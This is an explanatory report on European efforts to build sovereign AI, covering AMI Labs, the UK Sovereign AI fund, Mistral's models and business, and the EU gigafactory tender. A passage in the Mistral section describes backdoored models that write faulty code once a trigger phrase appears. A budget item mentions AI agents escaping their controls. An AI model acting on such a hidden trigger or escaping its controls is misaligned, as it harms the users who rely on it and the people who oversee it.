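A second European start-up is making a similar bet with a different method. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). This was Europe's largest seed round until Ineffable's a month later. The investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money, so they own about 23% of it (1.03 ÷ 4.53).

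AMI is based in Paris and also operates in New York, Montreal and Singapore, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). Three of the five investors that led its funding round are European (Cathay Innovation, Hiro Capital and HV Capital). The other two are the American firm Greycroft and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Nvidia invested in both AMI and Ineffable, so it gains whichever lab's method works.

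LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen next in a physical situation and what difference an action would make. A person about to push a glass off a table knows roughly what will follow without imagining every splinter. LeCun's method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, tries to do the same:

1. During training, the system hides part of a video.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another copy does the same for the hidden part.
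3. A second network, the predictor, uses the visible part's numbers to predict the hidden part's numbers.
4. The training reduces the difference between the prediction and the actual numbers.

The system doesn't have to predict pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. But it could make its predictions perfect and useless by giving every video the same numbers, so the designers have to add something to the training to prevent this. A robot with such a model can plan by predicting where several sequences of actions would lead and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal.

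LeCun's former team at Meta had some success with this. In 2025 it trained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The model could then guide arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and put down objects. It had 1.2 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model.

AMI's method may therefore need less compute than Ineffable's, but it needs much more outside data. The web has plenty of video, but Google owns YouTube, the largest collection. AMI has a better chance with recordings from factories, hospitals and robots, which no American lab yet has in bulk. European manufacturers could supply them, and Data Phoenix names industry, robotics and health care as the fields that suit the method best. Picking up objects is much simpler than running a factory, though. Even a perfect world model would not replace a language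 model for writing software or summarising a contract.

### The Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 with £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups. The fund takes shares, usually alongside private investors and on the same terms. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million, although the page's search-engine summary gives a maximum of £20 million. The fund could not have financed Ineffable alone, because the company's funding round was larger than the whole fund. James Wise, the fund's chair, is still a partner at Balderton, a private venture firm (ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*), so the fund has to guard against conflicts of interest when it deals with companies in which Balderton has a stake.

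The fund also offers help that a private investor can't. Its companies can get fast-tracked visas for foreign staff, research contracts of up to £10 million and access to national datasets. They can also apply for up to a million GPU hours (one hour on one AI chip) on public supercomputers. That is enough to run about 114 chips for a year, or all of Isambard-AI, the large public machine in Bristol, for just under eight days. At $2 an hour it is worth about $2 million, which is a lot for a company of ten people but almost nothing for Ineffable. The visas are probably more useful to Silver, who wants to hire specialists worldwide.

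UKTN counted eight companies with the fund's backing in April, but Sovereign AI (2026) called Ineffable only its second direct investment. The other six presumably received computing time instead of money. In November the fund announced three more investments:

- Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, received both money and compute (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)).
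- Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol, raised more than £500 million at a value of over £5 billion (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)).
- Agon, a defence company, raised $70 million at a value of $450 million (Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*).

A £10 million investment would give the fund about 3% of Agon but at most 0.2% of Fractile, so the fund is a significant owner only of companies that are still small.

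### What the state's stake in Ineffable is worth

The British Business Bank invested $20 million (£14.8 million) in Ineffable. That is 1.8% of the $1.1 billion round and about 0.4% of the company at its $5.1 billion valuation. The Sovereign AI fund seems not to have disclosed how much it invested. If it invested £10 million, the two together own about 0.7% of Ineffable, and if it invested £20 million, about 0.9%. Later rounds will reduce either figure unless the state buys more shares.

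The government's stake of less than 1% gives it almost no power under British company law. Shareholders with 5% of the votes can demand a general meeting, and those with more than 25% can block changes to the company's constitution. The government can vote and see the annual accounts, but it can't stop the board from moving the company to California.

The government could have negotiated further rights by contract, such as regular information or a non-voting seat at board meetings. It appears to have published no such terms, and the fund describes its offer as "market terms", which would not normally give a small investor a veto. Britain can get a veto through a "golden share", a single share with special powers, like those it keeps in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce to prevent foreign control. But those were state companies that the government was selling. On the same assumptions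 about the fund's investment, the state supplied only about 3% to 4% of the April round, and Silver could have done without that money.

Taxpayers could profit from the investment. If Ineffable were worth $100 billion and the bank's stake had not been diluted, the bank's $20 million would have grown to about $390 million. The Treasury would probably collect more than that in tax from the company's staff if they stayed in Britain.

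### Where the money goes

The fund is a small part of what Britain spends on AI. In June 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Of this, £750 million is for a new public supercomputer, which will join Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge by 2030, according to *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026). The £750 million includes £400 million for advanced chips. The government promised to spend £150 million of that £400 million on new inference chips, so that young British chip companies would have a first customer. Another £120 million will support hardware development. The government also said it would double the public compute available to companies in the Sovereign AI fund, according to IFA Magazine.

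The plan is more useful to universities and chip designers than to a lab that wants to train a frontier model. Ministers want twenty times as much public compute by 2030, but the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate would be several hundred times larger by then. The government relies on its AI growth zones for private data centres. The zones can bring machines to Britain, but an American company may own those machines, as with OpenAI's paused project.

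In October the new chancellor, John Healey, announced a further package of more than £600 million. The table combines figures from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) and Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026).

| Item | £ million | Main purpose |
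|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Security |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Security |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical systems | 70 | Security |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Security |
| Sovereign AI fund | 60 | Shares in AI companies |
| Sovereign AI's research procurement scheme | 60 | Buying research from companies |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Small firms and skills |
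| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Research on jobs and productivity |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Skills |
| Total | 606 | |

Security accounts for £415 million of the package, or 68%. No item is specifically for building models. The closest is the £60 million for the fund, about 10%, but little of that may reach a lab like Ineffable because the Treasury wants the fund to expand into robotics and manufacturing. By Budget day the package had grown to more than £700 million, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). That figure includes £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These bring security spending to £479 million, still roughly two-thirds of the total.

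Ministers have reasons to put testing models ahead of building them. An extra £120 million is a large sum for the AI Security Institute, but it would pay for only a small part of a frontier lab. The money that would make Britain a minor investor in building models can make it one of the best in the world at testing them, though it still needs American companies to give it access.

### How much control Britain has

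Critics can fairly say that Ineffable is British mainly in its people and address. American firms led its funding round, and Google supplies its compute. Google is also a shareholder, and it owns DeepMind, the lab most likely to compete with Silver in reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) notes that European politicians like to cite a lab such as Ineffable, although it runs on American machines.

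The October announcements follow the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits, access to their models and technical support, rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The lab is meant to protect Britain, but it would lose much of its equipment if Washington repeated the June order.

Also in October, Nvidia pledged $250 million for British research, in the form of computing time worth $50 million a year for five years. Researchers at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London will use this time, in data centres in Britain, to study the safety of AI agents. Nvidia also plans to buy minority stakes in five British start-ups. Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester says in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) that researchers who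 work mainly with one company's tools may produce safety tests that suit those tools. He wants the government to insist on open publication, which seems sensible and would be little burden on Nvidia. Few universities could pay for this much compute themselves, so refusing the offer would reduce British research without making Britain more independent.

Ineffable still has more freedom than DeepMind had after 2014. Its own board decides what to build, whom to sell to and whether to work for an army. Google is its preferred supplier but does not own it. Computer Weekly calls the supply deal "exclusive", but Google's announcement does not. If Google raised its prices, Ineffable could move to Amazon or Microsoft, but they are also American, so the switch would not protect it from the US government. Isambard-AI could not take over the work because it has only about 5,400 chips, which it shares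 among many users.

The government's best protection against a foreign takeover is its power as a regulator. Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers could, on security grounds, stop Google from buying a controlling stake in Ineffable even if the state owned no shares. They could also review a sale of the company's technology alone. But they could not use the Act to stop Google from offering Silver and his cofounders their old jobs back, and because Ineffable has no product, those seven people are most of what a buyer would want.

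## Mistral, a Paris company building its own models and data centres

Mistral, a French company, has models on sale, paying customers and data centres, all of which Ineffable still lacks. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in the largest share sale by any European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Its newest model, Large 4, is the best from outside the United States and China, but several Chinese models that anyone can download are better.

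### Founders and owners

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from DeepMind's Paris office, and Lample and Lacroix came from Meta's Paris research lab, where they had worked on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Like London's new labs, Mistral was started by people trained at American companies.

The founders raised €105 million within about two months, before they had a product. Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 and beat a Llama model nearly twice its size. In December, their Mixtral model roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Mistral then lost ground as American and Chinese companies spent far more. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributes this to a shortage of compute and funding, and describes how the company turned from competing directly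 with OpenAI to offering customers independence from foreign suppliers.

| Date | Raised | Valuation afterwards | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about €2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | about €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (US) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
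| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | Samsung (South Korea) |

American venture funds led the first three rounds, and industrial companies led the last two. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led the earlier of these. Samsung, which makes memory chips for AI servers, co-led the 2026 round with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined as new shareholders. Two existing shareholders, Nvidia and the French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, invested again.

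No outside investor seems close to controlling the company. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% in 2025, and the September 2026 round diluted that to about 9.5%, not counting any shares ASML bought in it. All the investors in that round together got about 14% (3 ÷ 21). In May, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that foreigners held less than 30% of the capital, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. Even if all the money in the September round came from abroad, the foreign share would have risen only to about 40% (30% × 0.86 + 14%), provided French shareholders sold none of their shares.

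Votes matter more than capital, however, and Mistral appears not to have published how many votes the founders hold or what vetoes its investors have. The French government also has a veto. An investor from outside the EU needs the economy minister's approval to take more than 25% of the votes in a French company that works on sensitive technology, including AI. In August 2025 The Information reported that Apple executives had discussed buying Mistral, which would have required the minister's approval.

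### Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and only a few experts are used at a time. For each token (a word or part of one), Large 4 picks 4 of 128 experts and adds one that it always uses (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). It uses only 49 billion of its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters, less than 5%, on any one token.

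This design saves computation but not memory. A customer must keep the whole model loaded, because any expert might be used for the next token. At one byte per parameter, that takes at least fourteen H100 chips. A bank or a ministry can afford this, but a small firm will usually pay somebody else to run the model.

The table compares the model with its open-weight rivals on Artificial Analysis's index in early October. The figures come from a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장*. A dash means the report gives no cost.

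| Model | Company | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 46.3 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 44.8 | about $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 43.6 | about $2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai (China) | 41.8 | – |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba (China) | 39.9 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba (China) | 39.8 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 39.5 | $0.27 |
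| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral (France) | 38.4 | $1.13 |
| Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 14 | – |
| Large 3 | Mistral (France) | 9 | – |

Large 4 is much better than Mistral's earlier models. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, calls it the best model from outside the United States and China. But DeepSeek's model scores slightly higher at about a quarter of the cost. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) also describes running costs as Large 4's main weakness. Large 4 ranked 64th among the 225 open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

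Large 4 looks better in Mistral's own tests. In a blind comparison that Mistral commissioned from Surge AI, professional annotators rated code from five models on a scale of 1 to 5. Large 4 came second with 3.74, behind Claude Opus 5 (4.22) and ahead of GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59). Professional annotators may notice qualities that automatic tests miss, but Mistral chose the task and the other models, and the test covered only coding.

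Cyber security is the model's strongest field. Mistral says it ranks among the top five on Artificial Analysis's cyber index. In one test on that index, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than they are. Defenders can use Large 4 for work that the American models decline, but attackers can download it too. Europe had no comparable model of its own in June, when Washington blocked European defenders' access to Mythos 5.

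On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers, so developers cannot train their models on them. Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 and eleven other open-weight models lost a similar number of points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French publication ActuIA. The drops fit Epoch AI's suspicion that makers of open-weight models train for the public tests more than other developers do. The new tests may also be harder in ways that hurt weaker models most. Either way, Large 4 is further behind the leaders than it seemed at its release.

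### How far behind Mistral is

In December 2023 Mistral was about a year behind. GPT-3.5 had powered ChatGPT since November 2022, and Mixtral reached its level thirteen months later.

The same calculation cannot be done for Large 4, because it requires the date on which any model first scored 38 on the same version of the index, and Artificial Analysis changed the version three weeks after the preview. A cruder estimate uses Mistral's rate of improvement. Its score rose from 9 with Large 3, released in December 2025, to 38 with Large 4 ten months later, or 2.9 points a month. Large 4 was 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version, and gaining 20 points takes about seven months at that rate.

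Seven months is probably an underestimate. A follower can improve faster than the leaders because it can reuse methods they have already proven. If the leaders gained only two points a month, the lag would be ten months. The gap is also wider on the new version of the index, at 33 points, though a point there is not equivalent to a point on the old one. A reasonable estimate is therefore seven to twelve months, close to the six to twelve that Negele and colleagues found for European models in 2025. Mistral has kept pace with the frontier but doesn't seem to have gained on it.

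The best Chinese open-weight models were ahead of Large 4 by up to eight points in early October, or about three months at Mistral's rate. Their lead has since grown. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 3 December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Raschka (December 2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Chips, sites and megawatts

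Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and the run took about two months. If each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run used 35% of that, a typical rate, the total is

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, roughly thirty times as many as Mistral used for its model. A shortage of compute therefore probably explains much of Mistral's lag. Britain's Isambard-AI has more chips than Mistral used, though they are older and slower, so a country with one large public machine could in principle attempt a model the size of Mistral's.

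Mistral used to rent its compute but now wants to own more of it. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to put 13,800 Nvidia chips in a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. A month earlier it had announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden, including a site of about 23 megawatts that is due to open in 2027. Its target at the time was 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027.

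In October Mensch raised the target in an essay that argued against leaving frontier models to others. Mistral now plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more capital (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). If the starting point is the 44 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel, it would have about 260 megawatts. OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Mistral would have about a seventh of that nearly two years later.

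Sixfold growth would also narrow the gap only slightly. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year and Mistral's runs grow in line with its capacity, Mistral will go from a thirtieth of the leaders' compute to a twenty-fifth.

The largest project is a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, that Mistral is planning with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The partners announced in May 2025 that the first phase would cost €8.5 billion, that operations would start in 2028 and that capacity would eventually reach 1,400 megawatts. That is about 70% of the capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for all AI data centres on the continent at the end of 2026. France's nuclear power stations make it easier to supply a site of this size there than in Britain. But Mistral will be one of four partners and may get only part of the capacity. MGX has also invested in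 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it has little reason to reserve capacity for a competitor of theirs.

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in its main rounds since 2023, which is small by American standards. OpenAI raised about eighteen times as much, $122 billion, in a single round that closed in March 2026. At about $60,000 per chip, the price implied by the Bruyères-le-Châtel loan, the €3 billion from Mistral's Samsung-backed round would buy some 57,000 chips, less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Mensch said the round was meant to train "bigger and faster models" (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*), but the money also has to pay for expansion abroad and a growing sales force.

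Mistral runs its European service on its own machines, under European law, and no American company operates them. Ineffable, by contrast, relies on Google's cloud. Mistral still depends on Nvidia for new chips. US export controls could stop the next delivery, although the chips already in France would keep working.

### How a company sells what it gives away

Anyone can download Large 4, so Mistral has to earn its money from other things. The weights work partly as advertising, since engineers can try a model before their employer signs a contract. Mistral then charges for several services:

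- It installs models on a customer's own servers, so that confidential data never leaves the building.
- It trains custom models on a customer's documents and tools, using a product called Forge.
- It rents out its own cloud, both for running models and for training them.
- It sells access to its models by the token and subscriptions to its assistant and coding tools.

The first two suit companies that cannot send their data to a provider abroad, or that worry about losing access to a closed model overnight. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral was pitching the model to companies with the second concern. These services also need many engineers at customers' offices, which makes them harder to expand than a chatbot. In 2025, the shipping company CMA CGM signed a five-year contract worth €100 million.

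Mistral's revenue has grown very fast from a low base. In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that annualised revenue (the current monthly rate multiplied by twelve) was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. In May he told the parliamentary inquiry that the target for the end of 2026 was €1 billion. OpenAI was already taking in more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Mistral planned to spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, as much as its revenue target, so it will need investors' money for some time.

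About 75% of Mistral's sales are in Europe and 30% in France alone, according to French Tech Journal. Some of its best-known customers also own shares in it, including ASML, BNP Paribas and Luxembourg. Because they would lose money if Mistral failed, their contracts are weaker evidence of the product's quality than contracts with outsiders such as BMW and HSBC.

The French trade press thinks the strategy makes sense, mostly because Mistral can't win on quality. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* judged that Mistral was clearly far behind in the model race, even more so after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, but could still find a market.

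### The French state and the armed forces

The French state invests in Mistral, buys from it and promotes it. Bpifrance owns shares in the company and is a partner in the Fouju campus. The Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, is a customer. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. But public money is probably a small part of Mistral's capital, most of which has come from private funds and foreign industrial companies. The state may help Mistral more through the orders it brings than through its money, since a contract with a ministry reassures other cautious buyers.

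Mistral's most important public customer is France's Ministry of the Armed Forces. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. The ministry's own AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. The agreement sets the terms for orders but doesn't show how much has been ordered. The ministry appears not to have published a list of what soldiers now use. Mistral has a separate partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop AI for the battlefield.

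An army has stronger reasons than a bank to want a domestic supplier. It needs to run models on classified networks with no connection to the internet, which rules out any model that runs only on an American company's servers. It may want to retrain a model on secret material. It also has to worry that a foreign government could withdraw a model, as Washington did in June, or that a company could object to how the army uses it, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons. Mistral could object too, but French ministers have more influence over a company in Paris.

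Chinese open-weight models would also meet the technical requirements, since the army could download them and run them offline, but they are harder to trust. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then, for example, write faulty code. Inspecting the weights cannot yet reliably reveal such a trigger. Nobody has shown that a Chinese lab has done this, but a defence ministry has to plan for the possibility. A French model three months behind the best Chinese one may therefore still be the better choice for the ministry.

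### Ecosia and the Chinese alternative

Ordinary companies have less reason to pay for that trust. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that promotes itself as green and independent of American technology, replaced OpenAI with Mistral in May 2026, then dropped Mistral less than five months later. Its founder, Christian Kroll, told Politico in an interview published on 6 October, the day Mistral released Large 4, that the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality.

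Ecosia has switched from Mistral to Melious, a German platform that runs open-weight models on servers in eight EU countries. The models include Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Ecosia can move between them instead of relying on one developer, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026).

According to 송, Kroll complained that Mistral's servers were often overloaded, and he thought Ecosia had been too big a customer for it. He considered its models a year behind the competition. He also doubted that a company reliant on foreign investors was truly sovereign, and he questioned whether France's nuclear power suited Ecosia's environmental goals. The last point annoyed some French commentators, including Cadot (2026) in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, who thought it brazen of a German company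 to raise it, given how Germany generates its own electricity.

Mistral did not answer Politico's request for comment, but Lample, its chief scientist, had replied in general terms at a press conference the day before. He invited customers to test the new model, offered early access, and said that building great models takes time. He also pointed out that Mistral gives customers the weights and helps them adapt the models.

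The complaint about quality is weaker than it sounds. According to Ecosia's help page, its AI summaries used Mistral Small 3.2, a small model from June 2025, so anything built on it in the autumn of 2026 would have seemed a year behind. Ecosia's chatbot used a newer model, but also a small one. Kroll has published no invoices or test results, so there is only his word for his figures on cost and quality. The overloaded servers are a more serious problem, because a company that sells reliable access has to provide it, and more compute would help it do so.

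Ecosia is also the only customer known by name to have made this switch. Mistral gained a similar partner in September, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a partnership to give people more choice in AI. Ecosia's departure shows that a company can have European servers, European data protection and a model nobody can withdraw, all without buying anything from a European lab, but it doesn't show that customers are leaving in large numbers.

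Since 11 August, Mistral has offered customers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has been on a US blacklist since January 2025. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* reports that Mistral's own flagship model had used a Chinese design since December 2025. Copying a published design is normal in the field and gives the Chinese developer no control over the model. Hosting a rival's model can also be good business, since Mistral earns money from the servers whichever model customers pick. But if they mostly pick Chinese models, Mistral will mainly be selling cloud computing while still paying for expensive research.

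Chinese models have drawbacks that remain wherever the models are hosted. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. The GLM model on Mistral's platform gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English, which is a real defect for a search engine that summarises the news.

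Mistral's own models also did badly, though only in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium denied their existence in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in ten answers in French and English. Large 4 refused in Chinese to write tributes to the victims of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes cited Chinese law. Mistral may have trained the models on text from China's censored internet, or on the answers of Chinese models. These are one writer's tests, with few French and English answers on the Xinjiang question, but 69 out of 70 is unlikely to be chance. Buyers who choose Mistral for its European values should test it in every language they use.

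The other risk is that Chinese labs stop publishing new models, which would leave the ones Ecosia has now far behind within a year. The US government may also force the choice. According to Le Recul, it announced four days after Mistral added GLM that it would ask its partners to choose a side. If it forced that choice, or if European governments banned Chinese models from sensitive work, Mistral would move from eighth place among open-weight models to first, a possibility its investors are partly paying for.

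### Whether Mistral is a frontier lab

Mistral does not train frontier models. It scores 25, while the leading American models score 58 or more, and it lags by seven to twelve months, which is a long time in a field where the best score rises every few weeks.

The definition used here also includes labs with the money and staff to make a credible attempt. Mistral narrowly meets it, with about 1,000 employees, €3 billion of new capital, its own data centres and a trillion-parameter model trained from scratch. It has a twenty-fifth of the leaders' training compute, so it would need a much more efficient method to catch up with them, but Mensch's plan relies mainly on more chips. Leading in open-weight models is a more realistic aim, since the Chinese labs are only a few months ahead and US export controls limit their supply of chips. Mistral can buy the same chips as OpenAI, as long as it can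 pay for them and Washington continues to allow the sale.

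## The European Union's public programme for computing power and models

In its largest AI project, the EU promises to buy computing time from up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running advanced models. In July 2026 it invited companies to build them. Officials value the plan at about €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and by early December it had not chosen a builder. The EU also backs a fund for large investments in growing companies and a group of companies, led by Italy's Domyn, that is training an open model.

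### What the public money buys

EuroHPC runs the gigafactory competition. It is a body based in Luxembourg through which the EU and 38 participating states buy and share supercomputers. It already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", which give researchers and small firms time on public machines. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 H100 chips.

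The €30 billion consists of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion that they hope to attract from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Each winning consortium pays to build and run its site, which governments will not own. Once the site opens, the EU and participating states buy computing time there for five years. EU law also allowed direct payments towards the equipment, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, but EuroHPC chose guaranteed purchases. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing for a site that never opens, but the consortium has to raise all the money first, and Europe is short of capital for AI.

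The table gives the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with chips counted in H100-equivalents. The host countries come from Agence Europe.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, committed | €100 million | €200 million |
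| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Possible host countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

National governments must at least match what the EU pays, so the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, half of it from the EU. The other €8 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating.

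Many sites would also get less than the maximum, because the EU will pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To collect the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment (1 ÷ 0.17). EuroHPC's estimate for a gigafactory, including the buildings, starts at €4–5 billion.

At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of Stanford HAI's figure for the world total. But they are unlikely to reach that size before 2029, and if the world total grows at its recent rate for just two more years, the same chips would be about 0.3% of it.

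Bidders can choose their chips, and EuroHPC favours the latest ones. Most of the chips will probably be American. The Commission has letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). EuroHPC wants gigafactories to be immune to foreign laws, but they would depend on US export policy for new chips, as Mistral does. EuroHPC asks bidders to have a European-controlled software system running within four years of opening, but only encourages them to add European chips.

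### Who may use the sites

EuroHPC will buy two kinds of service. Researchers and developers will get chips with the software needed to train and adapt models. Public administrations and small firms, which often have no AI specialists, will mostly get ready-to-use models. At the large sites, 60% of the public computing time will initially go to the first service and 40% to the second. The operator sells the rest of the site's capacity commercially.

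These commercial customers may include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The site's operator must be under European control, but a large foreign customer can run its own services on the chips it rents. EuroHPC exempts those services from the programme's sovereignty rules. The operator must still screen users, and a public oversight body must approve foreign access that could threaten European security.

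In March the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked for the capacity to go first to European start-ups, small firms and research institutes. It argued that renting publicly supported machines to the American cloud companies would help the firms whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. Open Future makes a similar objection, and also doubts that Europe will need computing sites of this kind and size. EuroHPC's reasons for admitting the American companies are that a site with no large customers may never find investors, and that the machines would still be in Europe if an American tenant left.

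The competition is for data-centre operators, so a consortium can win without planning to train any models. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, lists an average turnover above €200 million and experience of running an AI data centre among the conditions. Few AI labs in Europe could meet these conditions alone, but a lab such as Mistral could join a consortium or rent computing time from one.

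### Many expressions of interest, but no awards

In 2025, 76 respondents told the Commission they were interested in building gigafactories, proposing 60 sites in 16 countries (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025)). Their replies did not commit them to spending anything. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids, then moved it to 3 December after receiving none (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The lack of bids in October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last days. But on 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not yet approved their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence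 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

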